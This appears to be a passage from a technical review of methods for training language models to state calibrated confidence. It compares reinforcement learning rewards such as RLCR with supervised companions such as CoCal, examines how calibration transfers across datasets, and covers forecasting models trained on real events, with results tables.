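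Damani and colleagues also kept only problems with numerical answers, because verifier errors can make training unstable. Every calibration reward requires some similar selection. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls a task fully verifiable if the input alone determines the right output, and ideally verifiable if the input and some missing context together determine it. A task is unverifiable if people could still disagree after seeing everything relevant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that verifiable rewards complement human judgements but cannot replace them on subjective tasks.

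Uncheckable questions cannot enter the training set, so reweighting cannot correct for their absence and the model has to extrapolate. A signal may also mean something different on these questions. In algebra, a strong signal may arise because the model substituted its answer back into the equation and the two sides matched. A question about the best legal strategy allows no such test, so a strong signal there may reflect only how familiar an argument is. Nor can anyone measure the model's calibration on questions whose right answers cannot be established.

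### Inherited base rates

When a model predicts events in the world, its training outcomes also contain a base rate. In the CRISPR experiments that Bereket and Leskovec used, for example, half of the examples were positive, meaning that turning down one gene strongly affected a group of others. With a suitable algorithm, the model had an expected calibration error of about 0.04, but the test data had the same artificial balance.

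In the original data, strong effects are rare for most groups of genes. Bereket and Leskovec do not give the rate, so correcting the model's probabilities requires assuming one. If 5% of the cases in a new screen were positive, the standard base-rate correction would turn a prediction of 0.50 into 0.05, 0.90 into 0.32 and 0.99 into 0.84. A laboratory that relied on the uncorrected 0.90 would expect far too many of its experiments to succeed.

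Even with the right base rate, the correction would be only approximate. For negative examples, Bereket and Leskovec chose the genes that most clearly had no strong effect, so the data left out borderline cases. If those cases resemble positive ones, the corrected probabilities would still be too high in a full screen. They also tried stating the frequency of positive cases in the prompt, which might have let a model adjust to a new frequency, but this made the untrained model's predictions worse.

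A model that predicts its own success can inherit a base rate too. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a language model acting in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each step, the model stated the probability that it would eventually complete the task. Only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts, but its average confidence before training was 0.475. Training with each of four versions of a calibration reward lowered average confidence to between 0.08 and 0.16, and ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115.

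Hathidara attributes much of this improvement to learning the base rate. Stating the base rate of 5.7% at every step would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained models' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054. The models also learned more than the base rate, since their AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790.

The base rate also depends on whether each task or each step counts as a case. The untrained model completed about 20% of its tasks, but failed attempts took more steps and so made up a larger share of the data. A model that couldn't tell early steps from late ones would therefore learn a confidence near 5.7%, which is far too low at the start of a task.

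### Reinforcement learning or the scoring rule?

Much of the benefit comes from the scoring rule and could be had without reinforcement learning. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, show this for a model that gives each of several listed options a probability p_a. Let c_a be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. In the reinforcement learning version, the model samples an option according to its probabilities and receives the reward c_a − p_a. The average update is then

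Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇log p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)²,

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the model's parameters. The first step uses the fact that p_a ∇log p_a equals ∇p_a. The final expression is half of an ordinary supervised step that lowers the Brier score. Both methods therefore have the same optimum on the same data, including any bias in the data. When developers know the right option, supervised training gets there without the random variation from sampling.

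This equivalence depends on the reward. Yuan rewarded the model using the Brier score of the sampled option's probability. Suppose the right option has probability 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.1. Their rewards are 1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.84, 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 and 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, so the least likely wrong option gets the highest reward. In one run, accuracy on questions about a text's sentiment fell from 63.6% to 11.1%. RLCR avoids this problem because the model states its confidence separately from choosing its answer.

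Yuan also compared supervised training with four methods whose only feedback was whether a sampled option was right. On four datasets with unfamiliar options, supervised training followed by temperature scaling had an average ECE of 0.121, and all four methods had higher ECEs. The best of them roughly matched supervised training once it was also temperature-scaled. Neither approach was better when the right options were known.

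Antunes and colleagues consider reinforcement learning the right tool when only the result of the chosen action is visible. If a legal office sends a court letter to the wrong department, it learns that the choice was wrong but not which department was right. However, Yuan's experiment with bank customers' messages suggests supervised learning can handle this case too. The supervised method fitted the probability of each chosen option to its observed result and reached almost exactly the same accuracy as a reinforcement learning method. This works if every option has some chance of being chosen, because otherwise the data contains no results for options the system never tries.

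The case for reinforcement learning is stronger when the model must learn what to write before it states its confidence. In RLCR, the model first analyses the weaknesses of its answer. Developers have no correct analysis for it to copy, but they can reward whatever analysis leads to better-calibrated confidence. On HotpotQA, RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis. Asking a model trained only for correctness to write an analysis lowered its ECE just slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement came from training with the calibration reward, and a smaller part from the analysis.

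A supervised classifier did nearly as well on the kinds of questions used in training. Damani and colleagues built it by training a second language model to predict which of the first model's answers the verifier would accept.

| Method | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Correctness-only reward and classifier with log loss | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
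| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

On mathematics, the classifier was as well calibrated as RLCR and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but it required running a second large model. Like RLCR, it learned from a model's own checked answers, so reinforcement learning is not the only method with this advantage over imitation. RLCR's lead in calibration was clearer on kinds of questions absent from training, where equal performance on the training questions does not guarantee equal performance.

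### Is this an escape from the data distribution?

The best argument that reinforcement learning escapes the limit is that it can base a model's confidence on how often its own answers are correct, rather than on how often events appear in text. Web text mentions murders more often than blinks, but this need not distort the model's confidence if the model learns from its own results how far to trust its recall. A developer can produce new results by having the model attempt more questions, whereas collecting more text from the same sources would only reproduce their bias more precisely. If the model's internal signals indicate the same chance of being correct on every kind of question, training on a few kinds could be enough to calibrate it on many others, in whatever proportions they occur.

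The classical argument still holds, however, when Y stands for "the model's answer is right" and x for the signal. The model learns the frequency of right answers in its training sample, just as a supervised classifier would. Pretraining also limits which signals the model starts with. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an unresolved debate over whether training with verifiable rewards teaches new reasoning or mainly makes existing reasoning paths more likely. If a model has no internal signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones on some topic, the best it can do is state its average accuracy there, and training on other topics does not teach it that average.

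With reinforcement learning, a model's confidence no longer has to depend on the frequencies and attitudes in its pretraining text, but it still depends on the sample of questions on which the model learned to judge itself. The argument that reinforcement learning can't escape the limits of unrepresentative data is correct about what any method can guarantee from the training data alone. It doesn't rule out transfer, though, because it doesn't establish how often a signal keeps its meaning on new questions.

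## Tests on kinds of questions absent from training

Only experiments can show whether a model's internal signals mean the same thing on new kinds of questions. Researchers typically teach a model to report its confidence on one kind of question and then test it on others. This training usually makes the model less overconfident on the new questions, but it improves the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones in only some experiments.

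### From HotpotQA to six other test sets

Damani and colleagues used their calibration reward, RLCR, to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs containing the necessary facts, a third with only one, and a third with neither, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing.

The six other test sets covered trivia (TriviaQA), obscure facts (SimpleQA), everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500). The table gives averages over these six, with the ECE on ordinary HotpotQA questions for comparison. Each classifier is a second model of the same size that judges the first model's answers. The probe is a linear classifier that reads the first model's final layer.

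| Method | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: Brier score | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Same, with classifier (log loss) | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same, with classifier (squared error) | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
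| Same, with linear probe | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model's results match those of a model that claims 100% confidence in every answer. Such a model has an AUROC of 0.50, and its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate, which here is 46%. The correctness-only model nearly always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%. Its training had not included stating a confidence, so Damani and colleagues added a request for a number after each answer. The base model already had an ECE of 0.40, so most of the overconfidence was there before reinforcement learning.

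RLCR roughly halved the base model's ECE on the new questions, but its ECE there was still seven times its ECE on HotpotQA. These figures are averages, and the results differed widely between test sets. The next table compares RLCR with the better-calibrated classifier, which used log loss.

| Test set | Accuracy with RLCR | ECE: correctness-only | ECE: classifier | ECE: RLCR | AUROC: classifier | AUROC: RLCR |
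|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

RLCR's lead over the classifier in average ECE comes entirely from SimpleQA. Without that set, the classifier's average is 0.16 and RLCR's is 0.18. RLCR's lead in discrimination is more consistent, with a higher AUROC on all six sets, although the differences on GPQA and MATH-500 are within the margin of error.

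RLCR made calibration much worse on CommonsenseQA, raising ECE from the base model's 0.00 to 0.30. The RLCR model was right 91% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that error, and most of it must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA, where the model was right 12% of the time, most of the error must be overconfidence. If all the error on each set ran in one direction, the model's average confidence was 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA, a difference of only 15 points, while its accuracy differed by 79 points.

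### What a constant confidence would achieve

A model could also have a fairly low ECE on these sets if it stated the same confidence for every answer. If it had RLCR's accuracy on each set and always stated 50%, its ECE on each set would be the difference between 50% and its accuracy, which averages 0.23. Always stating 44%, RLCR's accuracy on held-out questions from the training mixture, would give an average of 0.24. RLCR's average was 0.21. Most of the drop from 0.46 could therefore have come from replacing near certainty with middling confidence, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

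The other measures are better evidence of transfer. RLCR's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.50 for a constant confidence, and its Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always stating 50%. The RLCR model also used the whole range of confidence on the new questions. On a SimpleQA question about who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, all three models named the wrong person. The base model stated 95% confidence and the correctness-only model 100%. The RLCR model stated 25%, after noting that the person it had named was not well known in the field.

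Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidences were consistent with each other. They sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the sum should not exceed 1. With RLCR, the sum was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on unfamiliar questions, so the model's total confidence in contradictory answers was too high. Even so, when the model answered each question many times, weighting the answers by confidence gave higher accuracy, averaged over the seven test sets, than choosing the most common answer.

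The improvement appeared in more than one model. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, average ECE on the six other sets was 0.48 after correctness-only training and 0.20 after RLCR, while AUROC was 0.53 and 0.65, respectively. With Qwen3-8B, ECE was 0.29 and 0.17, and AUROC was 0.62 and 0.71. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B had a higher ECE on HotpotQA, which it had trained on, than on the six sets it had not (0.23 versus 0.17), so similarity to the training questions is not the only thing that determines calibration error.

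### Training on mathematics

Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested the models on five other sets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA, GPQA and HotpotQA.

| Method | Mathematics: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: Brier score | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
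| Correctness-only reward | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Same, with classifier (log loss) | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Same, with classifier (squared error) | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Supervised warm-up, then RLCR | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

RLCR again halved the ECE of the correctness-only model, but this time it did worse than a constant confidence would have. With RLCR's accuracies on the five sets, always stating 50% would give an ECE of 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.25. Always stating 69%, RLCR's accuracy on held-out problems from the training collection, would give an ECE of 0.26, almost exactly the same as RLCR's. Little may have transferred from training beyond a level of confidence that suited mathematics. The model's discrimination improved only slightly, and its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.52.

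The last row adds a short supervised stage before reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, analyze the uncertainties in each of 500 solutions from the base model, then trained the model on the results. This gave the best confidence estimates on unfamiliar questions but lowered accuracy on them by 7 points. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field.

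Adding a one-sentence warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, but ECE rose to 0.21 and AUROC fell to 0.62. So part of the apparent gain in self-assessment probably came from giving low confidence to nonsensical answers, which are easy to recognize.

### When transfer depends on the training set

Some training sets prepare a model for new questions better than others. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) compared HotpotQA with MedCaseReasoning, a set of clinical diagnosis cases. They gave the models no supporting paragraphs for HotpotQA, so it tested memory as well as reasoning.

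They also compared two ways of stating confidence. In one, the model gives an answer and a single confidence. In the other, it lists several possible answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that must add up to 1. The most probable answer counts as its choice. They used RLCR's reward, with a penalty for probabilities that did not add up to 1. The table shows the ECE of Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

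| Test set | Form of confidence | No training | Trained on HotpotQA | Trained on medical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Single | 0.647 | 0.054 | 0.582 |
| HotpotQA | Distribution | 0.322 | 0.029 | 0.244 |
| Medical cases | Single | 0.612 | 0.454 | 0.355 |
| Medical cases | Distribution | 0.340 | 0.156 | 0.104 |

Training on HotpotQA cut the error on medical cases by 26% with single confidences and by 54% with distributions. Training on medical cases cut the error on HotpotQA by only 10% and 24%. Wang, Ma and Liu conclude that training transfers from HotpotQA to medical cases but not the reverse, and suggest that the two tasks require reasoning of different complexity.

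Part of the difference may simply be that the model learned less from training on medical cases, so it had less to transfer. Even on medical cases, its ECE with single confidences was still 0.355 after that training, while training on HotpotQA almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA.

Neither direction improved discrimination much. With single confidences, training on HotpotQA raised AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.642 to 0.838 but left it at about 0.65 on medical cases. The model became less confident about its diagnoses, but its confidence separated right diagnoses from wrong ones no better than before. In contrast, the HotpotQA-trained model of Damani and colleagues did discriminate better on other datasets.

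A question's difficulty can affect calibration more than its subject. In a separate experiment, Wang, Ma and Liu trained the same model on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and also tested it on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, and MedXpertQA, a much harder medical exam. With single confidences, ECE fell from 0.224 to 0.091 on MedQA and from 0.243 to 0.174 on MMLU-Pro, but only from 0.808 to 0.688 on MedXpertQA. After training, the model answered 79% of MedQA questions correctly, 71% of MMLU-Pro and 21% of MedXpertQA. So it was far better calibrated on moderately difficult business and physics questions than on hard questions about medicine, the subject it was trained on.

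On MMLU-Pro, the Brier score for single confidences improved in 13 of the 14 subject areas. For law it fell from 0.580 to 0.512, still about twice the 0.25 that always stating 50% would give. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, fell from 0.764 to 0.668 with single confidences but rose from 0.773 to 0.800 with distributions.

### Confidence read from internal states

In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) introduced CoCal, which trains a small companion network to estimate a model's confidence from its internal activations, so the model doesn't have to state it. They trained the model, Qwen3-8B, on about 40,000 mathematics problems with a reward based only on correctness. For each answer it gave during training, they saved its final-layer activations and the verifier's verdict. They then trained the companion to predict the verdicts from the activations, using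 supervised learning with a squared-error loss.

CoCal has two versions, both of which use a target of 0 for a wrong answer. For a right answer, one uses a target of 1 and the other uses the model's success rate on that question. For each measure, the table compares the better version with DCPO, which rewards reasoning and confidence separately, and with two methods that need no confidence training. The model was right 31% of the time on the factual questions, which come from five datasets.

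| Method | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Factual questions: ECE | Factual questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, correctness-only training | 0.339 | 0.723 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.129 | 0.904 | 0.322 | 0.739 |
| DCPO | 0.139 | 0.831 | 0.483 | 0.624 |
| RLCR | 0.105 | 0.857 | 0.354 | 0.666 |
| CoCal | 0.096 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.726 |

CoCal and RLCR were almost equally well calibrated on mathematics, but on factual questions RLCR's ECE was more than three times CoCal's. It was also higher than 0.21, the ECE that a model would have got by always stating 50% confidence. Testing only on mathematics would not have revealed this difference.

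The comparison may be unfair to RLCR. Ni and colleagues appear to have kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Damani and colleagues left out. This division can cause overconfidence. Ni and colleagues' RLCR model was also 9.9 percentage points less accurate on mathematics than the model trained only for correctness, whereas Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy. Even so, CoCal's results show that confidence can transfer from mathematics to facts without reinforcement learning of the confidence itself. CoCal requires access to the model's activations, and it leaves the confidence the model writes in its answers as unreliable as before.

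Other predictors based on internal states have not transferred between subjects. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) tried to predict, before a model started writing, whether it would answer correctly. Kale first trained probes on the activations of five open models after they had answered, when correctness is easier to predict, and then trained other predictors to reproduce those estimates from the activations before the answer. The questions covered factual recall, logic and mathematics, with three datasets for each.

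The method worked on datasets absent from training if they covered the same subject as the training data. On these datasets, the new predictors were better calibrated than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, given enough examples. Performance was much worse across subjects, and the new predictors had no consistent advantage. Kale concludes that the activations do not seem to contain one representation of confidence that works for facts, logic and mathematics.

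Two differences between the studies could explain why their results differ. CoCal's companion uses activations from the whole answer and was trained on a pool of about 250,000 answers. Kale's predictors use only the question and were trained on at most 500 examples in the transfer tests. Neither study tested it, but signs of trouble in an answer in progress, such as hesitation between alternatives, may mean much the same in any subject, while signs of difficulty in the question may be more specific to the subject.

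### Shortcuts in the confidence of agents

A high AUROC doesn't show which signal a model uses, and some signals are unlikely to transfer. Hathidara, who trained agents to predict their own success at each step, also used recordings from the text-based environments ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (online shopping). He trained a separate version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each environment and tested it on new recordings from the same environment.

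He then tested how well two trivial facts, the current step number and the length of the model's output, predicted success. The table gives the AUROC of each predictor. The last column shows what remained of the trained confidence after he removed the part these two facts could predict.

| Environment | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence | Step number and length | Trained confidence, remainder |
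|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two of the three environments, step number and length predicted success better than the trained confidence did. Failed attempts tend to be longer, so reaching a late step suggests failure. An agent that had learned only this rule would seem to predict success well in ALFWorld but would do badly in an environment where success normally takes many steps. The last column shows that the models had learned more than this rule, since the same correction left the untrained confidence near chance.

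In a further experiment with a live agent, Hathidara separated two abilities that the overall AUROC combines. The trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. It had therefore mainly learned which tasks were hard for it, and this knowledge depends on the tasks it has seen.

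### Why confidence transfers

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR generalized better than their classifiers: the model reasons about its uncertainty in writing, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves, and it can use the same internal representations for answering and for judging the answer. Several experiments help distinguish between these explanations.

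Written reasoning accounts for only part of the effect. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model to skip its analysis, its average ECE on the six other sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis reduced its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39. RLCR therefore kept about four fifths of its advantage over correctness-only training when the model wrote no analysis, although the model had been trained to write one throughout.

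What the model reasons about also affects its calibration. Wang, Ma and Liu trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HotpotQA with the long prompt used by Damani and colleagues, which asks for specific sources of doubt. On medical cases this gave an ECE of 0.339, compared with 0.454 for a short prompt and 0.156 for a prompt that asked for a probability distribution. Much of the distribution prompt's advantage was already present before training. A model that has to divide 100% among several answers can't give nearly all of it to each, so the format limits overconfidence on any subject.

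The second explanation is that a model under training sees its own successes and failures at many levels of ability. Damani and colleagues removed this range of ability when they applied the calibration reward to an already accurate model, and only to the text about its confidence. On the six other sets, the resulting model had an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.21 and 0.68 for RLCR. This fits the explanation, but they note that the already accurate model may also have been a poor starting point, for example because its outputs had become less varied.

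In a cleaner comparison, Ni and colleagues trained a second companion network with the same design, targets and number of answers, but took all the answers from the finished model instead of collecting them throughout training. On factual questions its ECE was 0.176, against 0.104 for CoCal. The answers collected throughout training included more mistakes, which might simply have taught CoCal to be less confident. But on SQuAD, one of the five factual datasets, where the model's accuracy was 31.7%, the two companions had almost the same average confidence (0.344 and 0.352), and their ECEs still differed (0.143 and 0.037).

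The benefit there came from matching confidence to accuracy at each level, not from lowering confidence overall. The comparison isn't perfect, because some other training settings also differed, including the order of the answers. It is still the best evidence that experience from several stages of learning helps confidence to transfer. Both companions acquired that experience through supervised training.

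The evidence that shared representations help is mixed. RLCR's advantage in discrimination over a separate classifier supports the idea, since the classifier receives only the text of the answer. But the linear probe used the answering model's activations and transferred worse than the classifier, with an ECE of 0.38 and an AUROC of 0.53. CoCal also used the final layer, but with a larger network and much more varied data, and it transferred well. Access to the model's internal states can evidently help but isn't sufficient, and a different network from the one that generates the answers can evaluate them.

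Some researchers make the broader claim that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised training. Wang, Ma and Liu relate their results to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, in which Chu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning better preserves a model's abilities in other domains. Damani and colleagues cite similar work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that supervised training causes more forgetting. Both claims concern task performance, and a model can keep its abilities but still be poorly calibrated.

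The comparisons of confidence give mixed results. RLCR discriminated better than supervised classifiers on unfamiliar questions. CalibSFT, a supervised stage trained on mathematics, gave better calibration than RLCR on other subjects but worse discrimination. CoCal did better than RLCR on both measures, so it is hard to credit reinforcement learning itself. Both CoCal and RLCR learn from the model's own answers as it improves, which may matter more than the algorithm that adjusts the confidence. None of these comparisons isolates the algorithm, which would require training the same network on the same answers with the same scoring rule, once by supervised learning and once by reinforcement learning, and then comparing the results on new kinds of questions.

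### Larger commercial models

The models that learned to report confidence in these experiments have 3 to 14 billion parameters. CoCal worked at both 8 and 14 billion, but that is a narrow range. Outsiders can measure how well calibrated commercial models are, but not how much of that calibration transferred, because they don't know which questions the developers used in training.

Kale measured the stated confidence of two commercial models from 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, after they had answered.

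| Model | Facts: ECE | Facts: AUROC | Logic: ECE | Logic: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better calibrated on facts and mathematics than on logic, so even a large model's calibration on one kind of question is a poor guide to its calibration on another. The ECEs probably exaggerate the models' overconfidence in ordinary use, because Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any set. Strong models solve nearly all of the easier mathematics problems, so this rule greatly increases the share of their failures. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ECE would be 0.30 on a sample where only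 65% of its answers were right. The AUROCs are more trustworthy because they do not depend on the proportion of right answers.

Wang, Ma and Liu tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, without selecting questions by whether it could answer them. Its stated confidence was well calibrated on MedQA, with an ECE of 0.042 and an accuracy of 94%, and fairly well calibrated on MMLU-Pro and HotpotQA, with ECEs of 0.099 and 0.084. On the harder medical questions of MedXpertQA, its ECE was 0.425 and its accuracy was 45%. Its average confidence must have been at least 80% on these questions, so it had hardly lowered its confidence, though it got most of them wrong.

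## Training on forecasts of real events

A model may do well on trivia questions because the answers were in its pretraining text. It can't have copied the outcome of an event that happened after developers collected that text. Training on such events therefore looks like the clearest way to keep a model's calibration from being limited by its pretraining data.

Real events are also hard to learn from because each has only one outcome, and even someone who had read all the news could often give only a middling probability. An overconfident forecast often scores well on a single event, so a model can learn the right level of confidence only by pooling many questions. What it learns therefore depends on which events people turn into questions.

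### The training loop and leaked answers

Waiting for new events would make training very slow, so researchers use events that have already happened but are more recent than the model's text. A round of training has four steps:

1. A program picks a question and a forecast date on which nobody knew the outcome.
2. The model receives the question, usually with news published before that date.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and states a probability.
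4. The program scores the probability against the actual outcome with a proper scoring rule, and the algorithm uses the score as the reward.

The main danger is that the model accidentally sees the outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. In feature leakage, the prompt contains information from after the forecast date, for example because a publisher updated an old article. In parametric leakage, the outcome was already in the pretraining text. Either kind can teach a model to be overconfident about events that have not happened yet.

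Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, tested their model only on questions whose forecast dates came after the last training question had resolved. They used OpenAI's o3 model to check the supplied news for information that was not yet available on the forecast date. They showed their model each training question only once, because it memorized the outcomes when questions were repeated.

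Turtel and colleagues also guarded against selection on outcomes by testing only on questions that were originally due to close before they built the dataset. Without this rule, if researchers built a dataset in July from questions with known answers, they could include "Will the minister resign by December?" only if the minister had already resigned, so the answer to every such question would be "yes". Turtel and colleagues did not apply the rule to the training questions, which may include too many events that happened early.

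### Early results on a prediction market

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, using the Brier score as the reward. On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a contract serves as the crowd's probability. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

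The table shows results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions for models trained on the larger set with two algorithms. ReMax subtracts an estimate of the expected reward from each reward. The modified GRPO omits the usual division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that can cause overconfidence. A missing forecast counts as 50% in the Brier score.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
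| DeepSeek-R1 14B, before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1, from late 2024 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained models were better calibrated than o1, a much larger model, but less well calibrated than the market. A ReMax model trained on only the 10,000 real questions already had an ECE of 0.067, so the extra questions and combining forecasts added little to calibration. The forecasts contained some information that the prices did not. In a simulation that bet one share against the market on every test question, bets based on ReMax's forecasts made a profit of $52, and those based on o1's made $39.

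The test questions were more recent than the training questions but came from the same market, so the results show that the improvement lasted into a later period but not whether it would carry over to other kinds of events. A follow-up, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), tested a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on automatically constructed questions and on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Training improved the model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model also did better on both sets than Qwen3-235B, which is seven times its size.

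### Fifty thousand questions from the news

Prediction markets supply relatively few questions, and most have yes-or-no answers. Even bad reasoning has about a 50% chance of answering such a question correctly, which makes the reward noisy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) instead used language models to write free-form questions from news articles, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The forecaster has to name someone and state the probability that the answer is right.

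One model wrote up to three questions for each of 248,321 articles from Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times. A second model rejected unclear questions, kept the best one from each article and removed hints. More than 40% of the questions it selected had contained the answer word for word. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made Qwen3-8B worse at forecasting, while training on 10,000 fully filtered ones made it better. The final dataset, OpenForesight, has 52,183 questions, about 7% of those generated.

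Chandak and colleagues used it to train OpenForecaster-8B, starting from Qwen3-8B. The model could receive up to five passages from a fixed news archive, all published at least a month before the question's resolution date. The 302 test questions came from five other outlets: Al Jazeera, Time, The Independent, Fox News and NDTV. Using different outlets reduced the risk that a good score would reflect the training outlets' habits.

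The test events took place between May and August 2025, after Qwen3's release in April, so the model could not have read about them in pretraining. The training events date from January 2024 to April 2025, and Qwen3's developers have not said when its pretraining data ends, so some of the training may have rewarded the model for recalling events rather than forecasting them.

OpenForecaster-8B answered about a third of the test questions correctly. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B and had a better Brier score than OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model.

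### Why one model kept answering "Unknown"

Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards on 207 questions made from articles in The Guardian. When rewarded only for correctness, the model became so overconfident that stating 0% confidence in every answer would have given it a better Brier score.

Their next reward, the same as RLCR's, was correctness minus the squared error of the confidence. It improved calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. Their final reward added an extra point for each right answer. This cut "Unknown" answers to about 4% of cases and raised accuracy without worsening the Brier score.

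Under RLCR, answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0, and an unlikely guess earns barely more. If an answer has a 5% chance of being right and the model states that chance accurately, the expected reward is 0.0025. The additional point for a correct answer raises it to 0.0525, 21 times as much. This difference matters more in forecasting than in school mathematics, because many forecasting questions have no likely answer.

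*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) argues that a model trained on a limited sample can learn different things under different proper scoring rules, even when the same forecast is best under each rule.

### How far the training carried over

Chandak and colleagues also tested OpenForecaster-8B, without giving it news articles, on SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects). Calibration improved on all three, although none involves forecasting. This agrees with the experiments in which researchers trained models on question answering and tested them on other subjects.

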